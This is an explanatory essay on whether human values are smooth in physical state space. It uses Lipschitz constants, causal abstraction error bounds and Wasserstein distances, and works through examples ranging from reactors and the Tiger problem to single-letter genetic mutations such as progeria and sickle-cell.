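# Whether human values are smooth in physical state space

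## What the question asks

Human values are smooth in physical state space if any two states of the world that are almost the same physically are also almost equally good. Take two fertilised human eggs whose genomes, each about three billion letters long, differ by one letter. At most positions the difference will never matter to anyone, but at a few it determines whether a child grows up healthy or dies in infancy, outcomes that nearly everyone would rate very far apart. The question comes up in ethics and in research on artificial intelligence because people and machines both plan with simplified models of the world. If physically similar states were always similarly good, a slightly wrong model could do only a little harm.

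### Distance, utility and the Lipschitz constant

A physical state is a complete description of a system at the finest level anyone is considering, such as the positions of all its atoms or all the letters of a genome. A utility function, written U, gives each state a number for how good it is, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Asking whether human values are smooth assumes that some utility function can capture them, though people disagree about what the numbers should be and some doubt that any single set of numbers could do so.

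A metric, or distance measure, written d, is a rule that gives every pair of states a number for how far apart they are. The lecture notes *Metric spaces* list three requirements: distance is never negative and is zero only between a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through another state is never shorter than the direct route. These requirements don't involve value or physics, so many rules qualify. For genomes, an obvious choice is the Hamming distance, the number (or fraction) of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Putting every two different states at distance 1 also meets the requirements, but it is useless because no state is then close to any other.

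Smoothness then has a standard definition. U is Lipschitz, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if there is some number L such that for all states x and y

|U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

In words, the difference in value between two states is never more than L times the distance between them. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. Baudier and Lancien (2025), in *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions*, define it as the least number that the ratio of the difference in output to the distance never exceeds, for any pair of different points. A single pair of states at distance d whose values differ by J therefore makes L at least J/d.

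In a one-dimensional example, the state is a single number, the lowest temperature in a greenhouse on a winter night. Value falls by 0.03 for every degree below 20 °C, down to 0.4 at freezing point, so L is 0.03 per degree. If the thermostat is off by half a degree, the owner loses at most 0.015. Now suppose the plants die of frost somewhere between 0 and −0.1 °C, and value drops steadily from 0.4 to 0 across that tenth of a degree. L is then 4 per degree, the slope of the steepest stretch, and the guarantee for a half-degree error is that the owner loses at most 2. This is true but rules out nothing, because no two states differ in value by more than 1.

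If the plants die within a thousandth of a degree instead, L is 400. If they die at one exact temperature, U is discontinuous and no L exists. For someone whose thermostat is accurate only to half a degree, these cases are all equivalent. In general, a Lipschitz bound is informative only for distances below 1/L, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 requires getting within 0.01/L of the intended state. Once L is so large that nobody can get that close, it makes no practical difference whether U is steep or discontinuous.

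This matters all the more because in many settings some L always exists. There are only finitely many genomes of a given length, and on a finite set every utility function is Lipschitz. If δ is the smallest distance between two different states, then L = 1/δ always works, because utilities differ by at most 1. Kania and Swaczyna (2025), in *Bourgain-uo sequential completeness in vector lattices*, use essentially this step to show that every bounded function is Lipschitz on any set, even an infinite one, whose points are all at least some fixed distance apart. Human utility is therefore Lipschitz on genomes, and on any world that someone records at finite resolution, so only the size of L is worth arguing about.

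For genomes, the constant L can be very large. If distance is the fraction of letters that differ, two genomes that differ by one letter are one three-billionth apart, and if changing that letter lowers the value from 1 to 0, L is three billion. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 would then require matching the intended genome to within a hundredth of a letter, which means matching it exactly, so the guarantee is only that identical states are equally good.

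The size of L depends on the unit of distance, so L should be compared with the smallest value possible for a utility function that reaches both 0 and 1. That minimum is 1 divided by the greatest distance in the space. If distance is measured in letters instead of fractions, the same utility function has L = 1, but the space is three billion units wide, so the minimum is one three-billionth. In either unit, the decisive letter makes L three billion times the minimum.

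One convenience of counting letters is that, for two-letter alphabets and for genomes under the Hamming count, L is the largest effect of changing a single letter anywhere in the space. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) defines the Lipschitz property for functions on strings and grids both by total distance and by what happens when exactly one coordinate changes. The two definitions agree because one can get from any string to any other one step at a time and add up the changes along the way.

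### Approximately Lipschitz

That is a strict test for a function that may behave well nearly everywhere. The weaker condition, "approximately Lipschitz", lets differences in utility exceed the limit either by up to a small fixed amount for any pair of states, or by any amount for a small fraction of pairs.

With slack, the condition is |U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) + B, where B is a small constant. Baudier and Lancien call such functions coarse-Lipschitz, and they describe the matching notion for embeddings as one that erases small-scale geometry but keeps large-scale geometry. The condition allows jumps smaller than B, so a coarse-Lipschitz function need not be continuous, as a remark in *Metric geometry of locally compact groups* (2014) confirms.

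Slack also makes a finite L possible for continuous functions that get infinitely steep. Kania and Swaczyna use one as a counterexample, the square root of the distance to some chosen set, capped at 1. At distance 0.0001 from the set, its value is 0.01, so the ratio of value to distance is 100. At a distance of one hundred-millionth, the ratio is 10,000, and it keeps growing as the distance shrinks, so no L works without slack. With a slack of 0.01, L = 25 is enough for every pair of points.

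Choosing too large a B makes the condition trivial. With B = 1, every utility function satisfies it with L = 0, because utilities never differ by more than 1. Baudier and Lancien similarly remark that coarse notions of embedding are uninteresting for spaces of bounded size. A small B, on the other hand, barely reduces the L that a big jump requires. If a one-letter difference lowers utility by 0.9 and B is 0.05, the L term must still account for the remaining 0.85, which keeps L above two and a half billion.

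For big but rare jumps the useful relaxation is to allow exceptions, and the clearest formula comes from work on fairness in automated decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proposes a Lipschitz condition as a norm: a system that classifies people should treat two people no more differently than some agreed metric says they differ. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, loosen it. Where h(x) is the score that person x receives, and x and x′ are two people drawn at random from the population, they require

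Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

Here γ is the slack and α is the permitted share of exceptional pairs. Replacing h with U and d with L·d gives the approximate Lipschitz condition for utility, with both relaxations. In the fairness setting, the designer starts with a metric and adjusts the scoring rule to fit it. But human values are not open to redesign in that way, so here the task is to find a metric that fits them.

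Rothblum and Yona's guarantee protects groups that are not too small, but they acknowledge that particular individuals and small groups can still face bias. Likewise, a utility function can be approximately Lipschitz even if the pairs of states that violate the condition include the ones somebody cares about.

When one moves from people to physical states, drawing pairs at random reveals almost nothing about whether U is smooth. Two random strings of a million bits differ at almost exactly half their positions. If distance is the fraction of positions that differ, d is about 0.5, and L = 2.1 allows a utility difference of about 1.05, which is more than any two utilities can differ. Practically every random pair therefore satisfies the condition, whatever U is. A useful test needs pairs that are close, such as a random string and the same string with one bit flipped.

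Whether a function is nearly Lipschitz also depends on whether one counts exceptional pairs of states or exceptional states. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) counts states, and calls a function on bit strings ε-close to Lipschitz if changing its value on a fraction ε of the strings would make it Lipschitz. Suppose that states are strings of a million bits, and that U is 1 when one particular bit is on and 0 when it is off. Among pairs of strings that differ in a single bit, only one in a million shows any change in value. But every string has a partner that differs from it only in the bit that determines U, and removing the jump between them requires changing the value of at least one of the two, so half of all states must be altered.

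### Changing the outcome and changing the goal

All of this keeps U fixed and changes the physical state. A different experiment changes the description of what is good, then has a person, an institution or a machine pursue the changed description. That description is a proxy, a value function that resembles U and is optimised in its place. The quantity of interest is the gap, measured by U, between the best reachable state and the state that scores highest on the proxy. The smoothness of U does not determine this gap, which can be large when U is smooth and zero when U is jagged.

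Suppose a village splits a fixed budget between food and medicine. Let a be the share for food, and let the value of a split be twice the smaller share, 2·min(a, 1 − a). An even split scores 1. Moving one percent of the budget changes value by at most 0.02, so the Lipschitz constant L is 2. If somebody writes down the goal but forgets medicine, an optimiser that maximises the food share sets a = 1, and value falls to 0. The village loses everything, even though value changes gradually, because the optimiser moves from the even split all the way to the edge of the space.

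In the reverse case, the utility function can jump between 0 and 1 when a single letter changes, and the proxy is exactly half of it. The proxy gives the wrong value for every state except those worth 0, but its best state is still the true best state, so pursuing that state loses no utility.

Arguments about fragility often use one experiment to draw conclusions about the other. A typical argument starts with a claim about outcomes, that removing one ingredient from a good world makes it horrible, and ends with a claim about descriptions, that leaving one ingredient out of a list of goals would be horrible too. The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow. Someone who pursues the shortened list produces whichever world does best on that list, which could differ from the good world in nearly every atom. The same mistake can also lead to a reassuring conclusion, when someone takes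 evidence that value changes gradually from state to state as evidence that a roughly correct goal is safe to pursue.

We therefore need to specify what is "slightly wrong". Abstraction error, the gap between a coarse model's predictions and what really happens, is primarily an error about outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, well known in the debate over AI risk, is about errors in goals. "Distance" also has a different meaning in each case, since outcomes involve the distance between two states and goals involve the distance between two value functions.

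### The continuity axiom is about gambles

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, has an axiom called "continuity". The axiom is about probabilities and, despite its name, does not claim that similar states have similar value. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, states it for any three outcomes where A is better than B and B is better than C. There must be some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a rational person is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

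The continuity axiom of expected utility theory does not involve physical distance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who axiomatised the theory in 1944, stated their axioms for preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, according to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*. If genomes A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. This holds whether A and C differ by one letter or a billion, so utility can differ by any amount between nearly identical genomes and still satisfy the axiom.

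Independence holds in the other direction as well. Stefánsson points out that a person may want to maximise something continuous when there is no risk, such as lifetime income, and still violate the axiom when choosing between gambles. Many people are inclined to do so. Let B be a wonderful society, let A be the same society plus one extra minute of happy life for one person, and let C be the extinction of humanity. Some would refuse to give up B for a chance of A if there were any risk of C, however small. Yet people go back across the road for a dropped £5 note, at some tiny risk of death. Stefánsson replies that refusing such risks might still be rational, even though people take them.

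Stefánsson does find a link between gradual value and the axiom, though. Suppose outcomes are ranked from worst to best in small steps and that, in place of any outcome between the extremes, a person will accept some gamble between its two neighbours. Suppose also that a higher chance of the good prize can always make up for a bad prize that is one step worse. Repeating this exchange makes the bad prize worse, one step at a time, until it is the worst outcome. If indifference is transitive, the person must then accept some gamble on catastrophe for the smallest improvement. Stefánsson avoids this conclusion by adding a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic and the exchange need not be available.

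Each step in that argument is a step in a ranking of outcomes by preference, and outcomes next to each other in the ranking may be completely different physically. So if somebody refuses every gamble on extinction, that is evidence about their attitude to risk, not about how many letters or atoms separate a good future from a terrible one.

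## How closeness of outcomes becomes a bound on lost value

Someone who plans with a simplified model may lose value if the model is slightly wrong. If utility is Lipschitz with constant L, the loss is at most roughly L times the model's error. This bound requires a precise definition of the model's error, which research on causal models provides.

### Causal models and their summaries

A causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and those values together make up the context. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. One can work out what would happen if somebody acted by modelling the action as an intervention.

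*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines what it means for a coarse causal model to approximate a detailed one. Its running example is El Niño, a climate pattern in which the surface of the equatorial Pacific is unusually warm. The detailed model has two variables, one holding the wind speeds at every point of a grid over the ocean and the other holding the sea surface temperatures at those points. An equation gives the temperatures in terms of the winds and some unmeasured outside causes. The coarse model also has two variables, C for the type of wind pattern and E for the type of temperature pattern. One value of E corresponds to what people ordinarily call an El Niño.

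An abstraction map, τ, links the two models by assigning each detailed state its summary. Many detailed states share a summary, so setting C to some value can correspond to many different wind maps. Some interventions don't translate at all, such as those that change only part of what a high-level variable pools together, so the modeller has to list which interventions are allowed. High-level interventions can also be unclear. Beckers and colleagues point out that in the ideal gas law, it isn't clear what it would mean to change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant.

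There are now two ways to get from a wind map to a prediction about E. One can act in detail and then summarise: impose the wind map, let the low-level equations produce the temperatures, and apply τ. Or one can summarise first and then predict, by translating the wind map into a value of C and letting the high-level equation give E. If both routes always lead to the same result, the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues think that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, and they measure the abstraction error by the worst-case distance between the two results:

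ε = max d_H( τ(M_L(u, w)), M_H(u′, w′) ).

Here w is a low-level intervention, u is a context, and w′ and u′ are their high-level translations. M_L and M_H stand for the states that the two models predict, and d_H is a metric on summaries. The maximum runs over all contexts and all allowed interventions. (If there are several ways to translate contexts, the definition uses the one with the smallest error.)

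Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of d_H to the researcher. Their example is a weighted distance over five variables, which might include a person's gender and height. Each weight represents how much the researcher cares about that variable, so someone who doesn't care whether predictions about gender are right can give it weight zero. (The result is then not strictly a metric, since two different states can be at distance zero.) The abstraction error between two models therefore depends on the researcher's choice of d_H, and a researcher who sets the weights by importance has already put some of their values into d_H.

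### From prediction error to lost value

Suppose that utility depends only on the summary, so that U(s) = V(τ(s)) for some function V on high-level states, and that V is L-Lipschitz under d_H. For each action a, let h(a) be the summary that the high-level model predicts and t(a) the summary of what would really happen. By the definition of ε these are at most ε apart. It follows that

|V(h(a)) − V(t(a))| ≤ Lε,

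so the model misjudges the value of any action by at most Lε.

Now let a planner pick the action â that looks best according to the model, and let a* be the action that really is best. Then

V(t(â)) ≥ V(h(â)) − Lε ≥ V(h(a*)) − Lε ≥ V(t(a*)) − 2Lε.

The outer steps use the bound just derived, once for each action, and the middle step holds because the planner preferred â. Choosing by the model therefore loses at most 2Lε of value. This bound holds however somebody carries out the chosen action in detail, because ε already covers the worst allowed wind map for each value of C.

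If a reactor's value is 1 at 300 °C and falls by 0.001 with every degree above that, a coarse model that predicts the core temperature for each control rod setting to within 2 degrees gives the value of each setting to within 0.002. An operator who chooses the setting with the highest predicted value then loses at most 0.004. The loss can come very close to that. If the model predicts 600 °C for setting A and 600.1 °C for setting B, but the true temperatures are 602 °C and 598.1 °C, the operator chooses A and loses 0.0039.

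The assumption that utility depends only on the summary is strong. Two states of the reactor can have the same temperature while only one has a technician standing next to the core. Let r be the largest difference in utility between any two states with the same summary. V assigns all such states the same number, and if that number is the midpoint of their utilities, it is wrong by at most r/2. Each use of the bound then contributes at most Lε + r/2, so the total loss is at most 2Lε + r, provided this V is still L-Lipschitz. Reducing r requires adding a variable to the summary, because better temperature forecasts don't affect it.

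### When the detailed model is wrong too

So far, all distances have been between summaries. Physical distance becomes relevant when the detailed model is itself slightly wrong, as it usually is. For example, one can derive the ideal gas law by first assuming that gas particles collide without friction, which is an approximation in the detailed model, and then replacing their kinetic energy with a temperature.

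Proposition 5.2 of Beckers and colleagues covers this case. Suppose that the coarse model is an exact abstraction of a detailed model whose own predictions are off by up to α in low-level distance. The coarse model's error is then at most kα, where k is the largest value of

d_H(τ(x), τ(x′)) / d_L(x, x′)

over the pairs of states x and x′ that the detailed model and the truth yield for the same intervention and context. Some such factor is unavoidable, because the low-level and high-level distances may have nothing to do with each other. It works like a Lipschitz constant for the map τ, although it can be much smaller than the actual constant, since it only counts pairs of states that really come up.

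*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves that Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. An error of α in the physical state therefore becomes an error in value of at most L·k·α, and a planner loses at most twice that. So utility can be steep in physical state space because people care a lot about small differences in the summary (large L), or because small physical differences produce large differences in the summary (large k).

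The choice of summary alone can make k large. Suppose the physical distance between two temperature maps of the Pacific is the largest difference at any grid point. If the summary is a region's average temperature, k is at most 1, because the average can't change by more than the largest change at any point. If the summary is instead "yes" when the average is at least half a degree above normal and "no" otherwise, with the two answers at distance 1, then maps that differ by a hundredth of a degree everywhere can get opposite answers, so k is at least 100. If fishermen's incomes vary gradually with temperature, this large k comes from the cutoff rather than from anything they value.

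### Uncertain outcomes

Most predictions are probabilistic. Beckers and colleagues put a probability distribution on contexts and use the average distance over contexts instead of the largest one. They still take the worst case over interventions, which can be too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70 °F doesn't usually consider reaching that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Their framework therefore also lets the modeller assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out an intervention.

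Another variant ignores small errors and records only the probability q that the distance reaches some threshold β. This also gives a value bound. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected misjudgement is at most Lβ + q, because the misjudgement is at most Lβ when the distance is below β and at most 1 in the remaining cases, which have probability q.

Sometimes we can't match the two models context by context and have only a predicted distribution P and a true distribution Q over outcomes. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Wasserstein distance W(P, Q). If P is a heap of sand to be reshaped into Q, W is the smallest average distance the grains can travel under any plan for moving them. W depends on how we measure the distance between single outcomes, which is called the ground metric.

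If V is L-Lipschitz, moving a grain from x to y changes its value by at most L·d(x, y). The average value therefore changes by at most L times the average distance moved. This holds for every plan, including the best one, so

|E_P[V] − E_Q[V]| ≤ L · W(P, Q),

where E_P[V] is the expected value of V under P. The derivation of 2Lε then goes through as before, with ε as the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the true distribution for any action.

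The bound L·W(P, Q) can't be improved in general if we know only V's Lipschitz constant, L, and don't use the fact that utilities stay between 0 and 1. This is because, by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, W(P, Q) equals the largest difference in expected value between P and Q over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

Asadi and colleagues compare the Wasserstein distance with two common alternatives. In their example, the environment randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁, while the model adds or subtracts c₂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite unless c₁ and c₂ are equal. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, is 1 whenever the distributions don't overlap, however close they are. The Wasserstein distance is the difference between c₁ and c₂. In the reactor, where the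 predicted temperature is 600 °C and the true one is 602 °C, the total variation distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 2 degrees.

One big advantage of total variation is that it doesn't require utility to be smooth. For any utility function between 0 and 1, however jagged, the expected utilities under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance. This is because total variation is the Wasserstein distance for the ground metric that puts all different states at distance 1, and under that metric L is at most 1. But the same metric counts a forecast that is off by 2 degrees as just as wrong as one that is off by 500.

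### Avoiding the choice of a metric, and hedging against change

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to choosing a metric on outcomes. They argue that choosing one forces the modeller to rate the importance of newly invented high-level variables. It also requires knowing what the model is for, and someone who knows this can directly test the actions the model recommends. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which needs no such metric. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from. The distance between the distributions is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome provides about the coin. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

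The paper's main requirement for an error measure is that when someone simplifies a model in two steps, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't guarantee this. In the paper's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, and the modeller deletes the influence of first one and then the other. With both units at their highest setting, the steps have divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors of the steps are 0.2 and 0.22 and the total is 0.37, which is within the sum. The Wasserstein distance also meets the requirement, but only if the maps between models never stretch distances, which corresponds to a k of at most 1.

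A Jensen–Shannon error also limits lost value. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most about 1.18 times the Jensen–Shannon distance, so an error of 0.37 means that expected utility is off by at most 0.44, whatever the utility function. But the bound is useless for the reactor forecast, because 600 °C has a Jensen–Shannon distance of 1 from the true 602 °C. Anyone who wants a guarantee about value needs a ground metric to tell small errors from large ones. The objections to metrics are reasonable when nobody knows what a model will be used for, but someone who wants such a guarantee knows something about the model's use.

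Background conditions can also change after the coarse model is built. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) consider, for both the detailed and the coarse model, every distribution of background conditions within a chosen 2-Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance is based on the average squared distance that probability mass moves between two distributions. They look for the linear abstraction map with the smallest error under the worst of these conditions. They measure error by the squared Euclidean distance between samples from the two routes, or by a Wasserstein distance if the distributions are Gaussian.

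Their guarantee has the same ingredients as Proposition 5.2. Before squaring, the error for each intervention is at most the sum of the error under the observed conditions, the shift allowed at the high level, and the shift allowed at the low level multiplied by the largest factor by which the map can stretch a distance. In tests on heavily corrupted images of coloured digits, their method had an average error of 215, against about 22,200 for a version that ignored possible shifts. On battery manufacturing data, the errors were 297 and 320 respectively, a gap much smaller than the spread of the results.

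Felekis and colleagues take the worst case of these errors over background conditions but only the average over interventions. A planner chooses a single intervention and is especially likely to choose one that the model overrates, so a small average error doesn't bound the lost value.

### Carrying the best action between levels

*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) shows that an exact abstraction may not preserve the best action, although the bound of 2Lε on the value lost by choosing with a model of error ε might suggest that it would. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it has to learn. The paper studies pairs of bandits that describe the same system in more and less detail, and examines what someone who has solved the detailed one can reuse in the coarse one. It measures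 abstraction error with the 2-Wasserstein distance because, unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance, it directly bounds the difference between expected rewards.

Their counterexample relies on symmetry. Suppose treatment 1 cures 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 cures 20 percent, and the coarse model has the same probabilities. Let the abstraction map swap the two treatments and swap "cured" with "not cured". Applying a treatment and then mapping the outcome gives the same distribution as mapping the treatment and then predicting the outcome with the coarse model, so the abstraction error is zero. Yet the map sends the best treatment to the worst one, and anyone who uses the mapped treatment in the coarse problem gets an average reward of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

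This doesn't contradict the 2Lε bound, which assumes that a state has the same value as its summary. That assumption fails here because the map turns good outcomes into bad ones. Zennaro and colleagues rule this out by requiring the map to preserve the order of rewards, but they find that this isn't enough, because the spacing of the rewards can still change. Suppose one action yields 0.5 for certain and another yields 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The certain reward is better on average. If the coarse model records the 0.5 as 0.1, the order of the rewards is unchanged, but the gamble now has the higher average.

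Zennaro and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, the reward discrepancy, which measures how much the map distorts the distribution of rewards. An action and its translation differ in expected reward by at most the abstraction error plus this discrepancy, much as r had to be added above. They also show that the best action remains best after translation if this sum is at most half the smallest gap in expected reward between it and any worse action. With a finite list of actions, a small enough total error therefore causes no loss of expected reward.

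If two actions are nearly tied in value, even a tiny error can change the choice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study when an artificial agent should rely on a learned model of its environment. In *Dual-Frontier*, they prove that arbitrarily small prediction errors can reverse the ranking of actions, though a reversal between nearly tied actions is harmless. They also prove that a model can get the value of every policy exactly right even when its total variation error is 1, the largest possible. Their bound on the planner's loss includes the model's error twice, once for the chosen policy and once for the worst case over all policies, plus a term for any failure by the planner to find the optimum of its own model.

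### Many steps, and the Tiger problem

Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves a version of the bound for an agent that acts over T steps and only partly observes its environment. The agent has only its history, the sequence of observations so far. Nixon merges two histories if no controller from some family, such as those with a fixed amount of memory, could make their future observations differ by more than ε in Wasserstein distance. The value that any of these controllers achieves then differs by at most L·T·ε between the original and merged models, and planning with the merged model loses at most 2·L·T·ε in value. L is the most that expected reward can differ between two histories relative to the distance between their future observations, so it is not a constant for physical states.

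The bound grows only in proportion to T because ε already covers the entire future. If we know only the error Δ of a single step and feed each prediction back into the model, the bound may grow much faster. Asadi and colleagues bound the error after n steps by Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹), where K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model's dynamics and the true dynamics. After ten steps, this bound is 10Δ if K is 1 and 1,023Δ if K is 2.

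Nixon also tests how much the choice of distance matters in a five-by-five grid world where the agent observes only which quarter of the grid it is in. If no error is allowed, the Wasserstein distance and total variation both give six classes of histories. With a tolerance of 0.3, total variation still gives six, but the Wasserstein distance gives four because neighbouring quarters are close together.

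The bound can be too loose to be useful, as it is in a standard test problem called Tiger. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Listening gives a noisy hint and a reward of −1, opening the safe door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Nixon puts L at up to 110, the difference between the best and worst rewards. With ten steps and an ε of only 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 220, enough to include opening the tiger's door twice. Nixon calls the bound vacuous here because the large penalty depends on the tiger's location, which the observations don't reveal. L can be arbitrarily large when rewards depend on such hidden differences.

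In Nixon's experiments with Tiger, which went up to ten steps, planning with the merged model lost no value. But these were easy cases. The controllers couldn't react to what they heard, so their only sensible plan was to listen at every step. Listening gives a reward of −1, while opening a door blindly gives −45 on average. With a gap that large, even a rather bad model would have led to the right choice. The result does show that a decision can be good even when the bound is useless.

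### The reactor with a meltdown threshold

Suppose now that the reactor core melts above 601 °C, which reduces the value to 0. Nothing else changes, including the model's maximum error of 2 degrees. The operator again chooses setting A, expecting 600 °C and a value of 0.7, but the true temperature is 602 °C and the core melts. Setting B would have led to 598.1 °C and a value of about 0.702, so the loss is about 0.702 instead of 0.0039.

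If the value drops from 0.699 to 0 over a hundredth of a degree, L is about 70 per degree and the operator's loss is at most 280. This bound rules out as little as the one for the frosty greenhouse did, and it falls below 1 only when the model is accurate to about 0.007 degrees. For a less accurate model, the bound would need a separate term for the drop.

A different metric can make L small again. If the summary records whether the core has melted as well as the temperature, and the metric counts the difference between melted and intact as 700 degrees, then value changes by at most 0.001 per unit of distance, as in the reactor without a threshold. But the prediction (600 °C, intact) and the truth (602 °C, melted) are now 702 units apart, so ε rises from 2 to 702 and 2Lε is about 1.4. Choosing the 700 also requires knowing how bad a meltdown is.

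Even without such weights, the result depends on when one compares the states. When its temperature passes 601 °C, the core that will melt is physically almost the same as a safe one at 600 °C. An hour later, many of their atoms are in different places, and most physical metrics would put the two far apart. Bisimulation metrics, which compare states by their rewards and the states they lead to, would already put them far apart at 601 °C. Under these metrics, the model's error is large from the start, and the bound becomes useful only if the model can predict whether the core will melt.

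## One changed letter in a genome, and how small differences grow or fade

The reactor with a sharp melting point is invented, but human genetics has real examples in which a single changed letter of DNA leads to severe illness and early death.

### Progeria and sickle-cell anaemia

Hutchinson–Gilford progeria syndrome gives children some of the signs of old age. They lose their hair and the fat under their skin, their joints stiffen, and most die of heart attacks or strokes. It affects roughly one newborn in four to eight million, according to *Towards delineating the chain of events that cause premature senescence*. About 90 percent of patients have the same change, a T in place of a C at position 1824 of the LMNA gene. The clinical review *Hutchinson-Gilford Progeria Syndrome* reports an average age at death of 14.5 years without treatment and about 18.7 with the drug lonafarnib.

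Genes encode proteins in three-letter words, each standing for one amino acid. The altered word stands for the same amino acid as the original, but the change still causes the cell to make a protein that lacks 50 amino acids. Before building a protein, cells make an RNA copy of the gene and cut pieces out of it at signals called splice sites. *Genetic Determinants of Wound Healing* (2026) explains that the new letter activates a splice site that is normally dormant. The cell then cuts out 150 letters too many. The shortened protein, progerin, disrupts the lining of the cell nucleus and leads to DNA damage. Almost every case comes from a new mutation, so the parents are healthy.

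The sickle-cell change is in HBB, a gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The sixth word of the gene changes from GAG to GTG, which swaps one amino acid for another. People who inherit the change from both parents have sickle-cell anaemia, which *Novel Insights Into the Protective Role of Hemoglobin S and C* describes as highly lethal. But a single altered copy protects against malaria. In the same paper's data from Burkina Faso, people with one altered copy had about 70 percent lower odds of carrying malaria parasites. Their odds of severe malaria were 85 percent lower in the Kenyan study *Human candidate gene polymorphisms and risk of severe malaria in children* (2018), and 75 percent lower in a pooled analysis of three African studies in *Improving the diagnosis of severe malaria in African children using platelet counts* (2022).

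So the harm done by the changed letter depends on the other copy of the gene and on where the child lives. Where malaria is common, changing the letter in one copy makes a child safer, but changing it in both makes the child gravely ill. The first and second changes are the same size in Hamming distance. In a country without malaria, the first change brings no such benefit. A utility function on genomes therefore makes sense only if we hold the rest of the world fixed.

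### How little most changes do

In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (2025), Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues sequenced a family of 28 people with five technologies. They estimate that each child has 98 to 206 new mutations, an average of 74.5 of which change a single letter. Most of the others are insertions or deletions in stretches of repeated DNA. One family is a small sample, but *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism and variability in germline mutation* (2019) found about 70 single-letter changes per child in 33 families.

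Inherited differences are far more numerous than new mutations. A typical genome differs from the standard reference genome at 4.1 to 5.0 million positions, according to *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations*. Two healthy strangers differ by millions of letters, while a child with classic progeria differs by only one from the healthy child who would have grown from the same egg without the mutation. If we used Hamming distance to guess how differently two lives will go, we would get these cases badly wrong.

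Nobody can test every possible single-letter substitution to find what share is harmful, because there are about 9 billion of them, three at each of three billion positions. Even the 150,119 people in *The sequences of 150,119 genomes in the UK Biobank* (2022) together carry only 7 percent of them.

Researchers can estimate the share of mutations that are harmful by looking for traces of natural selection, which keeps harmful variants rarer than neutral ones. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) did this for the noncoding genome, the roughly 98 percent that doesn't encode proteins, in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*. They estimate that mutations in 7 to 9 percent of it are harmful, counting any that reduce reproductive success by more than one part in 100,000. Between 79 and 85 percent of those harmful mutations have an effect smaller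 than one part in 1,000. If we apply these shares to a child's 75 or so new single-letter changes, about six or seven are harmful by this standard, and about one has an effect larger than one part in 1,000.

Changes to proteins are much riskier. Di and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 25 percent of mutations that alter an amino acid reduce reproductive success by more than 1 percent, while 20 percent are neutral and fewer than 1 percent are beneficial. But reproductive success is a poor substitute for utility, because a painful disease that starts at 60 hardly affects how many children someone has.

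Prediction models address disease more directly. Google DeepMind (2023) released AlphaMissense, which covers all 71 million possible missense variants, meaning single-letter changes that replace one amino acid with another. Inside Precision Medicine reported that the model rated 57 percent of them likely benign and 32 percent likely pathogenic. It left the rest unclassified. Human experts had classified only 0.1 percent. Missense variants are less than 1 percent of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes, so even if AlphaMissense were right about all of them, the harmful missense variants would make up about a quarter of a percent of all possible changes.

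"Pathogenic" also covers everything from modest trouble late in life to death in childhood. *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues, 2025) presents popEVE, a model built to compare severity across genes. The researchers set thresholds at which popEVE and AlphaMissense each caught half of a group of diagnosed children with severe developmental disorders. At those thresholds, AlphaMissense also flagged 44 percent of the general population, while popEVE flagged 11 percent. By popEVE's strictest standard, 96 percent of about 500,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health study, have no severely harmful missense variant. This is partly because the participants are relatively healthy adults, so anyone who died in childhood is excluded.

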